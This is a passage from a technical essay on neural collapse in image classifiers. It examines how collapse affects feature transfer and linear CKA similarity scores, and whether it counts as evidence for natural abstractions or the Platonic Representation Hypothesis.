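If a feature vector contains only the label, no later processing can recover anything else about the image. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to separate the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and objects and sends every new photograph to one of two points. A classifier that uses these features to recognise all ten original classes can give only one answer for each point, so it will be right about at most two of the ten classes, which is 20% of the photographs.

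Yang and colleagues could still recover the ten original classes after training on five merged labels, so real networks do not collapse completely. But a network can lose useful information well before complete collapse.

Hui and colleagues tested this with two datasets. They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, and a ResNet18 to tell four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal. They saved copies of each network at several points in training, then fine-tuned each copy by training all its weights further on the individual digits or the eight original classes. The more collapsed the saved copy was, the lower its accuracy after fine-tuning. This evidence is only correlational, because the more collapsed copies had generally trained for longer, and long training may make a network harder to adapt for other reasons.

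Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, provide stronger evidence. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine objectives, eight networks for each, and kept the resulting features fixed. They then trained linear classifiers on these features for eight other datasets. They measured class separation as

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

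where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between images of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all images. At full collapse $R^2$ is 1. The table gives results for six of the nine objectives, with accuracies in per cent.

| Objective | $R^2$ | ImageNet | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.35 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
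| Label smoothing | 0.42 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Extra weight decay on the final layer | 0.57 | 77.7 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
| Penalty on large scores | 0.60 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.64 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 0.85 | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

The networks differ by less than one percentage point on ImageNet but by 45 points on Cars. Across all nine objectives, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the other datasets was −0.93. Squared error gave by far the least useful features.

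The objectives differ in more than class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature within one objective, cosine softmax. This objective computes each score by dividing the cosine between features and class weights by the temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 increased class separation ($R^2$) from 0.56 to 0.77 and left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but accuracy on Cars fell from 45% to 26%.

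Separation does no harm on Pets because 25 of its 37 cat and dog breeds are also ImageNet classes, so features that keep mainly the ImageNet label already contain much of the information needed to tell the breeds apart. Slightly greater separation even helped there, and it also helped when Kornblith and colleagues trained a new classifier for the original 1,000 ImageNet classes on a small set of images. They describe the features as "overfit" to the training classes, not to the training images.

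These results don't necessarily contradict Galanti and colleagues, who link better transfer to collapse in the new classes, because Kornblith and colleagues measured collapse in the training classes. Clusters can get tighter in the training classes while getting looser in the new ones. When Galanti and colleagues used smaller learning rates, $V$ tended to be lower on the training classes but higher on the new ones, and accuracy on the new classes was generally worse.

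Fine-tuning removed most of the differences between objectives in Kornblith and colleagues' study. Average accuracy on the other datasets after fine-tuning was 86.2% for cross-entropy and 85.6% for squared error. Hui and colleagues found that collapse was still a disadvantage after fine-tuning, but their networks had first trained with only two labels, and their digit experiment fine-tuned on just 500 images. A network trained on 1,000 classes has more useful information in its earlier layers than one trained on two, and a larger dataset can do more to retrain the later layers.

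### Choosing a layer to compare

Kornblith and colleagues used linear CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same images, to find which layers the loss affects. Networks trained with different losses were highly similar through most of their layers and differed clearly only in the last third. The agreement in earlier layers therefore does not depend on the details of the loss. It could come from the photographs, but also from the one-hot labels or the architecture, which all these networks shared.

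For finding shared concepts, the layer whose features work best on tasks outside the training set is a better choice than the last layer of a network with a long tunnel. By that layer, the network has organised the image but has not yet discarded what other tasks need, whereas the last layer has lost much of what the labels leave out. Going all the way back to the pixels would not help, because although they contain all the information in a photograph, they are the same for both networks regardless of what either has learned.

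This layer has to be found separately for each network. It may lie before the middle of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, but at the end of a network trained on ImageNet with varied images. On CIFAR-FS, Galanti and colleagues found that the last layer worked better for new classes than the layer below it. They had trained that network on many classes and with augmented images, both of which weaken the tunnel. Researchers who compare two networks at the same relative depth may therefore be comparing the extractor of one with the tunnel of the other. Probes can prevent this mistake, but high probe accuracy in both networks shows only that both contain the information, not that they arrange it the same way.

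## How much similarity between networks does collapse create by itself?

Two networks that collapse fully on the same labels end up with the same last-layer geometry, so any similarity measure that ignores rotation and scale gives them a perfect score. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which many researchers use to compare networks, is one such measure. Its formula is simple enough that we can calculate the score two networks would get if they shared only their labels.

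### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. Pass the same images through two networks and write the features as two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image and one column per feature. The networks may have different numbers of features. After subtracting its average from every column, compute

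$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F},\qquad K=XX^\top,\; L=YY^\top.$$

$K_{ij}$ is the dot product between the features of images $i$ and $j$ in the first network, and $L_{ij}$ is the same dot product in the second. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the tables $K$ and $L$, each treated as a vector. It is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other.

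Rotating or rescaling either network's features leaves the CKA score unchanged, but stretching them in one direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this combination because networks trained from different starting weights tend to share the directions in which their features vary most. In a test on ten networks with the same design, they matched each layer to the most similar layer in another network. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA and 45.4% with linear regression. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget part of their training data, recommends CKA because most of the random differences between training runs don't affect the score.

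### The score of two collapsed networks

Take $C$ classes of $n$ training images each. At full collapse, the centred features of every image equal its class mean, and the class means form a simplex frame. If their length is $\ell$, then $K_{ij}$ is $\ell^2$ for two images of the same class and $-\ell^2/(C-1)$ for two images of different classes. This table is a multiple of a simpler one:

$$K=\frac{\ell^2Cn}{C-1}\,P,\qquad P_{ij}=\begin{cases}\frac1n-\frac1{Cn} & \text{same label}\\[2pt] -\frac1{Cn} & \text{different labels.}\end{cases}$$

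$P$ takes a list with one number per image and replaces each number with its class average minus the average over all images. Doing this twice has the same effect as doing it once, so $P$ is a projection. Its trace is $C-1$, the number of dimensions it projects onto. $P$ depends only on which images have the same label.

For a second collapsed network with $C'$ classes of $n'$ images each and projection $P'$, the multiples cancel, and

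$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(PP')}{\sqrt{(C-1)(C'-1)}},\qquad \operatorname{tr}(PP')=\sum_{a,b}\frac{n_{ab}^2}{n\,n'}-1,$$

where $n_{ab}$ is the number of images with label $a$ in the first training set and label $b$ in the second. If the labels are the same, $P=P'$ and the score is exactly 1. The architectures, the starting weights and the content of the images make no difference. Neither does the loss, as long as it leads to a simplex after centring, so a network trained with squared error would match one trained with cross-entropy.

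The table applies the formula to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. These are calculations for ideal collapse, not measurements.

| Labels of the first network | Labels of the second network | $\operatorname{tr}(PP')$ | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten true classes | The same | 9 | 1 |
| Ten random classes | The same random classes | 9 | 1 |
| Ten true classes | Twenty, each true class split at random | 9 | 0.69 |
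| Ten true classes | Five, the true classes merged in pairs | 4 | 0.67 |
| Ten true classes | Ten, after redrawing half the labels at random | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Ten random classes | Ten other random classes | 0.0016 | 0.0002 |

For the merged classes, the four dimensions of the second network lie inside the nine of the first, so the score is $4/\sqrt{9\cdot4}$. For the split classes, it is $9/\sqrt{9\cdot19}$. Two networks that memorised the same meaningless labels therefore score higher than two that both learned to tell dogs from ships but were trained with different numbers of classes.

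### Incomplete collapse

Real networks keep some variation within classes, but linear CKA is not very sensitive to it. The score weights each direction by the variance along it, and collapse concentrates the between-class variance in $C-1$ directions. Suppose that in both networks half the total variance is within the ten classes, spread evenly over 100 feature directions perpendicular to the class means. The networks would score 1 if this within-class variation matched completely, and would still score about 0.92 if it did not match at all.

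The score doesn't depend much on equal spacing either. If each class shrank to a point but the ten points had independent random positions in 512 dimensions, two such networks would still score about 0.98, because random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular. A score near 1 is therefore weak evidence even for NC2.

When the spacing between classes is very uneven, the similarity between two networks depends more on whether they have the same classes as neighbours. In the low-rank solution of Súkeník and colleagues for ten classes, each class is close to six others and far from three, and the loss doesn't determine which. Two networks with this arrangement would score 0.71 on average if their neighbours were assigned at random, and 1 if they had the same neighbours.

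### New images

Both networks learn from labels that give the class of each training photograph. Neither could have memorised the label of a test photograph, so they can place it in the same class only if they respond to its content in similar ways.

Suppose that two networks send every test photograph exactly to one of ten corners. The formula for CKA still holds if we replace the training labels with the networks' predictions. Suppose also that each network classifies 90% of the photographs correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes. If their errors are independent, the networks agree on 81% of the photographs and score 0.62, whereas identical errors would give a score of 1. Two networks that had memorised the same random labels would probably make unrelated predictions on new photographs, and so score close to zero.

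In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained five networks on the true labels of CIFAR-10 and five on one shared set of shuffled labels, all to a training loss near zero. They compared the networks with a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis, which looks for matching directions in two sets of features and ignores any invertible linear transformation. On the training images, the final outputs were nearly identical within each group. On test images, the outputs were similar only among the networks trained on true labels.

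In the later hidden layers, however, the networks trained on shuffled labels were no more similar to each other than to networks trained on true labels, even on training images. Full collapse would have made their last-layer features match. These networks trained for only 100 epochs, so they had probably fitted the labels without collapsing. Networks trained on the same labels must therefore agree in their outputs once the loss is low, but whether their features agree also depends on how far those features have collapsed.

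Agreement on test images also shows only that both networks have learned to recognise dogs, since the labels used to train them already defined dogs as a class.

### Nearest neighbours within a class

Nearest-neighbour measures instead count how many of each image's $k$ closest images are the same in both networks. *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) lists them with CKA among the measures for testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

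At exact collapse, all 5,000 training photographs of dogs map to the same point, so they can't be ranked by distance. Just short of collapse, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog photograph are all dogs, and only the small remaining variation within the class determines which ones. Shrinking this variation a thousandfold would not change the ranking, but it would almost eliminate the variation's effect on linear CKA.

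If the remaining variation were unrelated in the two networks, their lists of ten neighbours would share 0.2% of their entries on average. That is ten times the overlap for completely unrelated features, but still tiny, so an overlap of 30% would have to come from something besides the labels. Two almost fully collapsed networks could have a CKA near 1 whether they shared many neighbours or almost none.

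This advantage depends on each class having many more images than the number of neighbours compared. With ten images per class, each image's nine nearest neighbours in any collapsed network would be the nine others in its class, so comparing nine neighbours would show complete agreement because of the labels alone.

### Measurements across random seeds

Kornblith and colleagues (2019) found a result close to what collapse predicts. They compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and counted the dimensions in which their features behaved alike. The layer just before the classifier had 64 units, and the networks shared about ten dimensions there, the same as the number of classes. Full collapse would give nine, so the networks shared about as many dimensions as the labels can explain.

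Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures in *ReSi*, mostly on the final hidden layer. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) explains that they chose this layer because it feeds directly into the classifier, which ties the tests to the model's behaviour.

One of their tests used groups of five networks trained on the same inputs, with a different share of random labels in each group. They checked whether networks from the same group were more similar than networks from different groups. For a ResNet18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, both CKA and Jaccard similarity, a nearest-neighbour measure, separated the groups perfectly. Changing the labels was therefore enough to change the features noticeably, even with the same images and architecture. The test only ranks pairs of networks, so it doesn't show how large the change was.

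Another test compared networks that differed only in their random seed. For the same ResNet18, the rank correlation between the CKA score of a pair of networks and how much their predictions differed was only 0.30, where 1 would be perfect. CKA was therefore a poor guide to which pairs of these networks behaved most alike.

### Measurements across training objectives

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 pretrained vision models on 23 image datasets. Thirty were supervised classifiers, twenty were self-supervised (trained on images without class labels, for example by filling in hidden parts), and fourteen had learned to match images with text. They computed linear CKA between all pairs of models on images from each dataset's training split, using last-layer features for the classifiers.

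If all the classifiers had collapsed on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they would have scored close to 1 with each other on its training images. But a group made up mostly of supervised models had low similarity on ImageNet and high similarity on Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. Nine of the thirty classifiers had trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, which could explain some of the difference. The large variation that remains within classes in ImageNet networks could also explain some of it. The ideal score of 1 is therefore a poor prediction for large practical models.

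Ciernik and colleagues mainly asked whether a pair of models that is relatively similar on one dataset is also relatively similar on another. Across all pairs of datasets, the average correlation was 0.76. It was highest for comparisons among self-supervised models and lowest between supervised and image-text models. Architecture and model size mattered less. The objective was partly confounded with the training data, because only image-text models had trained on the largest collections. However, the pattern was similar when the reference models were a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer trained with each of the three objectives.

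They suggest that supervised and image-text models overfit to the categories they learn, so their features carry over less well to images outside those categories. Another possible reason they give is that the layer they used for self-supervised models may be further from the training task. The first explanation is consistent with the comparison of losses by Kornblith, Chen and colleagues.

How finely the labels are divided can also affect which inputs a model places close together. With linear CKA, models trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes were more consistent with each other across datasets than models trained on the larger version of ImageNet. With a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours, the order was reversed. Ciernik and colleagues attribute the reversal to the larger version's finer classes, which force a model to keep more detail.

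In a smaller comparison, four architectures were more consistent with each other when trained on photographs of places than when trained on ImageNet. The researchers suspect that the narrower training set leads to similar specialised solutions rather than to a general representation of reality.

### Controls for comparing last layers

Attributing last-layer similarity to the images first requires a label-only baseline. The simplest is the calculation above, using the training labels for training images and the networks' predicted labels for test images. For networks that have not fully collapsed, a better baseline is to shuffle the images within each class in one network and recompute the score. This keeps the class means and the amount of variation but removes any match between the networks' representations of individual images. Shuffling the class means instead shows how much of the score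 comes from both networks placing the same classes near each other.

Comparing two networks on held-out images prevents memorised labels from producing agreement. An even better test uses images from classes that neither network was trained on and that do not closely resemble the training classes.

Subtracting each network's class means from its features before computing CKA limits the comparison to within-class structure. In the earlier example with half the variance within classes, this would increase the difference between complete within-class agreement and none from 0.08 to almost 1. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) makes a related correction to CKA. Its adjusted score still matched corresponding layers across five ResNet-18s with different starting weights.

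*Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) gives some reason to expect networks to agree within classes. It reports that networks learn to classify the examples in real datasets in a similar order, and one-hot labels do not specify an order within a class. But such agreement could also come from simple properties such as brightness, or from a shared architecture. Comparing untrained networks with the same architecture provides a check on both explanations.

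Finally, the networks can train on different label sets. When Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, using the same test images for both, only the early layers were similar. The coarse labels of Yang and colleagues allow a more precise comparison. One network could train on the ten CIFAR-10 classes merged into five pairs, and another on five entirely different pairs. If both collapsed completely, they would score 0.375 on the training images. If both kept all ten original classes equally far apart, they would score 1, even though each had trained with only five labels.

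## Is neural collapse evidence for natural abstractions?

An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before the observation by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

$$\frac{P(N\mid E)}{P(\text{not }N\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid N)}{P(E\mid \text{not }N)}\cdot\frac{P(N)}{P(\text{not }N)}.$$

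Let $N$ be the claim that image classifiers come to share concepts because the world contains summaries that any capable learner would use. This is the convergence part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, applied to image classifiers. If $N$ is false, networks agree only because people train them in similar ways. Let $E$ be the observation. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

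Suppose the simplex appears with probability 0.95 whether or not $N$ is true, and the few runs that fail to collapse do so because of the optimiser or too little training. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so someone who gave $N$ a probability of 0.5 before seeing the simplex should still give it 0.5 afterwards. Seeing the simplex in all 21 of Papyan and colleagues' published runs would not change this, because the combined likelihood ratio would still be 1.

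A supporter of $N$ might put the probability of a simplex at 0.97 if $N$ is true and 0.95 if it is false. Observing a simplex in one run would then raise the probability of $N$ from 0.5 to 0.505, and observing it in 21 independent runs would raise it to 0.61. But the 21 runs are far from independent. They all used cross-entropy, one-hot labels and weight decay, so if these produced the simplex in one run, they probably did so in the others.

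### What the simplex leaves untested

Training on random labels is close to a direct test of how likely the simplex is when the classes are not natural categories. A class of randomly chosen dogs, ships and frogs has no natural summary, but Zhu and colleagues' wider networks still collapsed towards a simplex on such classes, as the unconstrained features model predicts.

It is also hard to see why $N$ would make the simplex more probable. People think of dogs as more like cats than like ships, but in a simplex all three are equally far apart. Someone who expects networks to learn human concepts and the similarities between them might even give the simplex a lower probability under $N$, say 0.90. Observing the simplex would then lower the probability of $N$ from 0.5 to 0.49.

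Measuring collapse also does not test either of the two conditions for a natural latent (mediation and redundancy). Suppose the parts of the system are the two halves of a photograph, half of all dogs are black and half are brown, and the coat is visible in both halves. Even if we know the photograph shows a dog, seeing the left half still tells us the dog's colour in the right half. The halves share one bit of information that the class leaves out, so the class does not mediate between them.

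In this example, class and coat colour together could satisfy both conditions. A fully collapsed network has discarded the coat colour, so its last-layer features would not be the natural latent. To test redundancy, a researcher could cover half of each photograph and check whether the other half still determines the features. NC1 to NC4 don't test this because they are measured only on whole photographs.

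The parts could also be different dogs. The natural latent would then be the general properties of dogs, such as their typical shape and size. The corner where a network places dogs contains none of these properties, because any other corner would work equally well. The earlier layers may store them, but the measures of collapse do not include those layers' weights.

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), which discusses neural collapse directly, argues that supervised training in effect maps each class to a single code word and loses much of the other information, including what a model would need to complete or generate images. In the example above, a model given only the class would fill in the missing half of the dog with the wrong colour half the time.

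*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) also discusses neural collapse, and its argument could be used to support $N$. In a classification task, the true rule that assigns images to classes ignores all variation within a class. A model that recovers this rule must therefore ignore that variation both in its output and in its last-layer features (NC1).

This makes NC1 very probable if the network has found the true rule. For randomly labelled photographs, the "true rule" is just the list of labels, and a sufficiently large network that trains for long enough will memorise that list and very probably show NC1 too. Observing NC1 therefore does little to distinguish a network that has found a real pattern from one that has memorised random labels.

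### Shared pressures

Networks may also agree on more than the simplex, and this agreement too can have explanations other than $N$. The post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that learners arrive at the same abstractions when they face similar selection pressures in similar environments. It compares this to convergent evolution, which gave sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins similar bodies although their ancestors were very different.

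The post describes this as a less ambitious alternative to the natural abstraction hypothesis, and one more likely to be true. The agreement can be real, useful and robust in experiments, but it may disappear when the architecture, training pressure or optimiser changes. Agreement between similar learners is therefore weak evidence about what a very different learner would do.

The post is about learners in general, but its argument fits neural collapse well because researchers know most of the pressures and can change them one at a time. If some classes are much rarer than others, the weight vectors of the rare classes move closer together. Under squared error, removing the bias terms changes the optimal frame from a simplex to an orthogonal one. The photographs can stay the same in both cases, except that the first changes how many there are of each class.

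A defender of $N$ can reply that shared pressures may themselves come from the world. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because of how water flows around a moving body, so their resemblance is evidence about water. Similarly, any learner with limited memory has to compress what it observes, and how well it can do so depends on regularities in the world.

This is a good reply for features that have to work on new photographs, but it doesn't apply to the simplex, because the simplex compresses regularities in the table of labels, not in the photographs.

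Even if the agreement between networks depends on the photographs, it may not extend to all learners. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet consist of pictures people took of things that interested them, with cameras designed for human eyes. Two networks trained on such pictures might agree on categories that a learner with other senses, or one working at a much smaller scale, would never use. Adding more photographs of the same kind would not reveal this difference.

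### Labels that people chose

The network could get natural abstractions from the labels. People sorted the photographs into dogs, cats and ships because they already found these categories useful. If human categories are natural, a network that collapses onto them ends up with natural categories.

That may be true, but the network did not find the categories independently. Convergence means that learners arrive at the same abstractions without being given them. When researchers train two networks on the same labels, the networks' agreement does not show whether those labels are natural. The labels may be good evidence about people, but that evidence existed before anyone trained a network.

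A better argument uses accuracy on new photographs. If the CIFAR-10 labels are random, the training set contains no information about the label of a new photograph, so average accuracy cannot exceed 10%. With the true labels, a good network reaches about 95%. The true classes must therefore correspond to something that new photographs share with those in the training set.

The evidence about the world comes from a network's accuracy on new images, not from its geometry. In most of Papyan and colleagues' experiments, that accuracy changed very little during the terminal phase of training. Someone who already knows a network's accuracy therefore learns little more about its classes from its later collapse.

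Accuracy on new images also does not show that a class is natural. Coarse CIFAR-10 merges the CIFAR-10 classes into five, with aeroplanes and dogs sharing one label. Yang and colleagues' results imply that a network can assign these five labels to new photographs with more than 93% accuracy, although hardly anyone would call "aeroplane or dog" a natural category.

Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. If a mental state occurs both when a person sees a horse and when they mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night, it is unclear what makes the state represent horses rather than "horses or cows on dark nights". *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that methods based on covariance, such as those used to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, cannot settle this question. It suggests studying what a representation does in a task. The merged labels are a literal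 example of the problem, since the network reliably maps both aeroplanes and dogs to the same corner.

Finally, a network can classify images correctly while using different cues from people, as its mistakes on adversarial examples suggest. So if a network and a person agree about which ordinary photographs contain dogs, that does not show that they have the same concept of a dog.

### Recovering hidden variables from labels

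In the arguments so far, a label gives a network only the class of a photograph. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) proves that labels can provide much more information under certain conditions. The paper does not discuss neural collapse, but its theorem is one of the best reasons to think that classifiers can learn about the world.

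They assume that each image comes from a latent vector $z$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, whose entries might describe such things as size and colour. A continuous function $g$ turns the latent vector into the image $x=g(z)$, and no two latent vectors give the same image. Each class $c$ has a central vector $v_c$, and its latent vectors cluster around the centre with density

$$p(z\mid c)\propto e^{\kappa\, v_c\cdot z}.$$

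A larger $\kappa$ means tighter clusters. All classes are equally common, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that an image with latent vector $z$ belongs to class $c$ is

$$P(c\mid z)=\frac{e^{\kappa\, v_c\cdot z}}{\sum_k e^{\kappa\, v_k\cdot z}}.$$

This has the same form as the softmax at the end of a classifier. With unlimited data, cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these true ones. Write $h(z)$ for the features the network computes for the image $g(z)$. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two classes gives

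$$(w_c-w_{c'})\cdot h(z)=\kappa\,(v_c-v_{c'})\cdot z.$$

If the differences between class centres span all $d$ dimensions, these equations imply that $h$ is an invertible linear function of $z$. The network then represents every latent variable, up to a linear transformation, although it learned only from class labels. This requires at least $d+1$ classes, so a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 could recover a latent vector of at most nine dimensions.

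Reizinger and colleagues distinguish their result from an earlier one by Roeder and colleagues, who proved that different models trained with a discriminative objective learn representations related by a linear transformation. The newer result relates a network to the variables that generated its data rather than to another network, which is closer to what the natural abstraction hypothesis requires.

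#### Is the theorem compatible with collapse?

Full collapse, in which all images in a class have the same features, would contradict the theorem's conclusion. If two dog photographs with different latent vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$ had the same features, the left side of the last equation would be the same for both. The difference $z_1-z_2$ would then be perpendicular to every difference between class centres. Since these differences span the whole space, $z_1$ and $z_2$ would have to be equal. A network that meets the theorem's conditions therefore keeps all the variation within each class.

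The two results differ because they describe different training problems. In the theorem, the classes overlap, so any image could belong to any class with some probability. For example, three class centres could lie in a plane, with dogs at 0°, cats at 120° and ships at 240°, and $\kappa=2$. A typical dog image at 0° then has a 91% probability of being a dog, while a slightly cat-like one at 30° has probabilities of 83% for dog, 15% for cat and 3% for ship. To get both sets of probabilities right, the network needs different features for the two images.

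In ordinary training, each photograph has one fixed label, and a large network can push that label's probability towards 100%. The network can then give both photographs the same features. The theorem also leaves out weight decay and assumes unlimited data, whereas a real network can memorise its finite training set.

Even without memorisation, well-separated classes make the latent variables hard to learn. With $\kappa=50$ in the same example, each photograph shows a dog with probability within $10^{-18}$ of 1. The exact optimum still requires different features for the two photographs, but the loss is almost zero without them, so learning the difference would barely reduce it.

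Simulations by Reizinger and colleagues show this effect. With 100 classes and five latent dimensions, a linear readout of the features explained 99.7% of the variation in the latent variables at $\kappa=10$ but only 65.5% at $\kappa=50$. Recovery was also harder with more latent dimensions. At $\kappa=10$, the readout explained 97.2% of the variation with ten dimensions and 82.1% with twenty. The researchers suggest that training stalls once simple features are enough to bring the loss close to its minimum.

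Unlike the simplex, the recovery of latent variables needs some connection between labels and images. When Reizinger and colleagues redrew up to 80% of the labels at random, recovery got only slightly worse, but it dropped substantially when they redrew all of them.

They attribute this robustness to the symmetry of the noise, which they say should leave the best scores unchanged. But in the three-class example, redrawing 80% of the labels lowers the best probability for the typical dog from 91% to 45%. The noise still treats all classes alike, so the order of the classes stays the same, which may be enough for approximate recovery.

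#### Variables the labels leave out

Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify objects in five image datasets with other known variables, such as the object's size. They then used a linear predictor to estimate these variables from the networks' features. For Shapes 3D, the correlation between predicted and true object size was 0.21 from the pixels and 0.99 from the features of a ResNet18. For smallNORB, the correlation for elevation rose from 0.15 to 0.79. Both networks also represented the object's category almost perfectly.

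A linear predictor could recover the object's size from these networks' features, so the networks had not mapped every image of a category to one point. They had trained for 100 epochs and may have stopped well before collapse. As with the hidden classes of Coarse CIFAR-10, the predictor's success does not show how large the remaining variation was.

The theorem only partly explains these results, because it assumes that every latent variable affects the class probabilities. In dSprites, another of the collections, an object's position is irrelevant to its category, but the features represented position with a correlation of 0.99. Position was already easy to read from the pixels, with a correlation of 0.92, so the network may have just preserved it from the input.

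For photographs, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, in which people marked properties such as pose or brightness. A linear classifier could predict most of these better than chance from the features of two trained networks. It could also predict some of them, such as whether an image was unusually dark, from the features of an untrained network. The researchers concede that the marked properties are probably not the true latent variables.

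#### Classes without class labels

The same paper reports a result that resembles collapse without class labels. In this setup, every training image has its own label, and the network learns to recognise each image even after random alterations such as cropping. The paper proves that, under similar assumptions, the weight vectors for all images of the same class become equal. In a simulation with 1,000 images and 100 classes, the weights predicted the class centres almost perfectly.

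Under these labels, two dogs are no more alike than a dog and a ship, so the classes come from the data. But the model's assumptions already include the classes, because they require altered versions of one dog photograph to have the same distribution as altered versions of any other. Real alterations don't turn one dog into another, and the researchers note that this part of their model may be unrealistic.

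The theorem also assumes that a suitable set of latent variables exists. According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), most recent methods for aligning representations or extracting concepts make the same assumption, namely that learning reverses the process that generated the data. So Reizinger and colleagues show that a classifier could find the world's variables if the world has the right structure. The natural abstraction hypothesis claims, in part, that the world does have this structure.

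### From shared tasks to a shared world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader case that agreement between networks reflects the world. It proposes that successful networks represent their inputs in similar ways, and that this common representation is a statistical model of reality.

For the first part, they compared 78 vision models by how many nearest neighbours the models shared on photographs of places. Models that did well on more tasks, out of a varied set, were more similar to one another. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models, though the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

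"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why different networks' representations would converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.

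For the second part, they offer a mathematical argument about an idealised world made up of separate events. A learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together in time or were drawn at random. In the best solution, the dot product of two observations' features equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

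Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If they occur together twice as often, it is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and one caption, the images co-occur in the same pattern as the captions. A vision model and a language model should then learn the same table of dot products, which describes the events themselves.

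#### Applying the argument to a classifier

Huh and colleagues cite Papyan and colleagues once, as evidence that models trained to make predictions also learn which things occur together, but do not otherwise discuss neural collapse. We can apply their formula to a classifier by counting two photographs as occurring together if they have the same label.

With ten equally large classes, a pair of dog photographs then occurs ten times as often as it would by chance, so its PMI is $\log 10$, or about 2.30. A dog and a ship never occur together, so their PMI is minus infinity, which no finite features can reproduce exactly. The PMI table therefore has only two values, one for pairs with the same label and one for all other pairs, and the dot products in a collapsed network follow the same pattern. By this analogy, the network has learned the statistics of the labels instead of those of the world.

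The argument also requires observations that preserve all the information about an event, but a label preserves very little. Knowing which of ten equally common classes a photograph belongs to provides about 3.3 bits of information, and with 1,000 classes it provides about 10. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two inputs share limits how closely their representations can match. In one test, shortening the captions of pictures made language models less similar to vision models, and a one-hot label is like an extremely short caption.

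They also limit their claim to systems that perform well on many tasks, because a single task may have shortcuts that work without representing reality. They give ImageNet classification as an example of an objective that constrains a representation less than training on many tasks does. Classifying photographs into ten categories is an even narrower task.

One of their measurements fits this limit. CLIP models, which are trained to match images with text, were more similar to language models than other vision models were, but they became less similar after further training on ImageNet classification. The researchers did not measure collapse, so the drop might have another cause, but training towards one-hot labels would probably remove some of the information that images share with text.

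Controlled experiments give some support to the argument from shared tasks. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* reports that training on several tasks led models to develop similar geometries, even when the models had no tasks in common. But some tasks interfered with adding new cities to what a model had learned, even after it had trained on all the tasks. Training on more tasks can therefore make networks' representations more similar without making every later task compatible with the common representation.

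#### What the networks would converge to

Critics also question whether models that share a representation are converging on reality. In the idealised world, reality is a sequence of events, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* argues that representations cannot converge to such a sequence because it is not itself a representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* finds no consensus about what the representations are converging to.

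Huh and colleagues also mention a social explanation. AI researchers often try to imitate human performance and favour designs that run well on available hardware. Both habits could make networks more alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. This explanation overlaps with the one from shared pressures.

Their argument therefore supports $N$ better when it concerns models trained on many tasks with rich data. It gives little reason to count the last-layer simplex as evidence for $N$, since the simplex appears most clearly in networks trained for a long time on a single task with simple labels.

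### Hidden classes and early similarities

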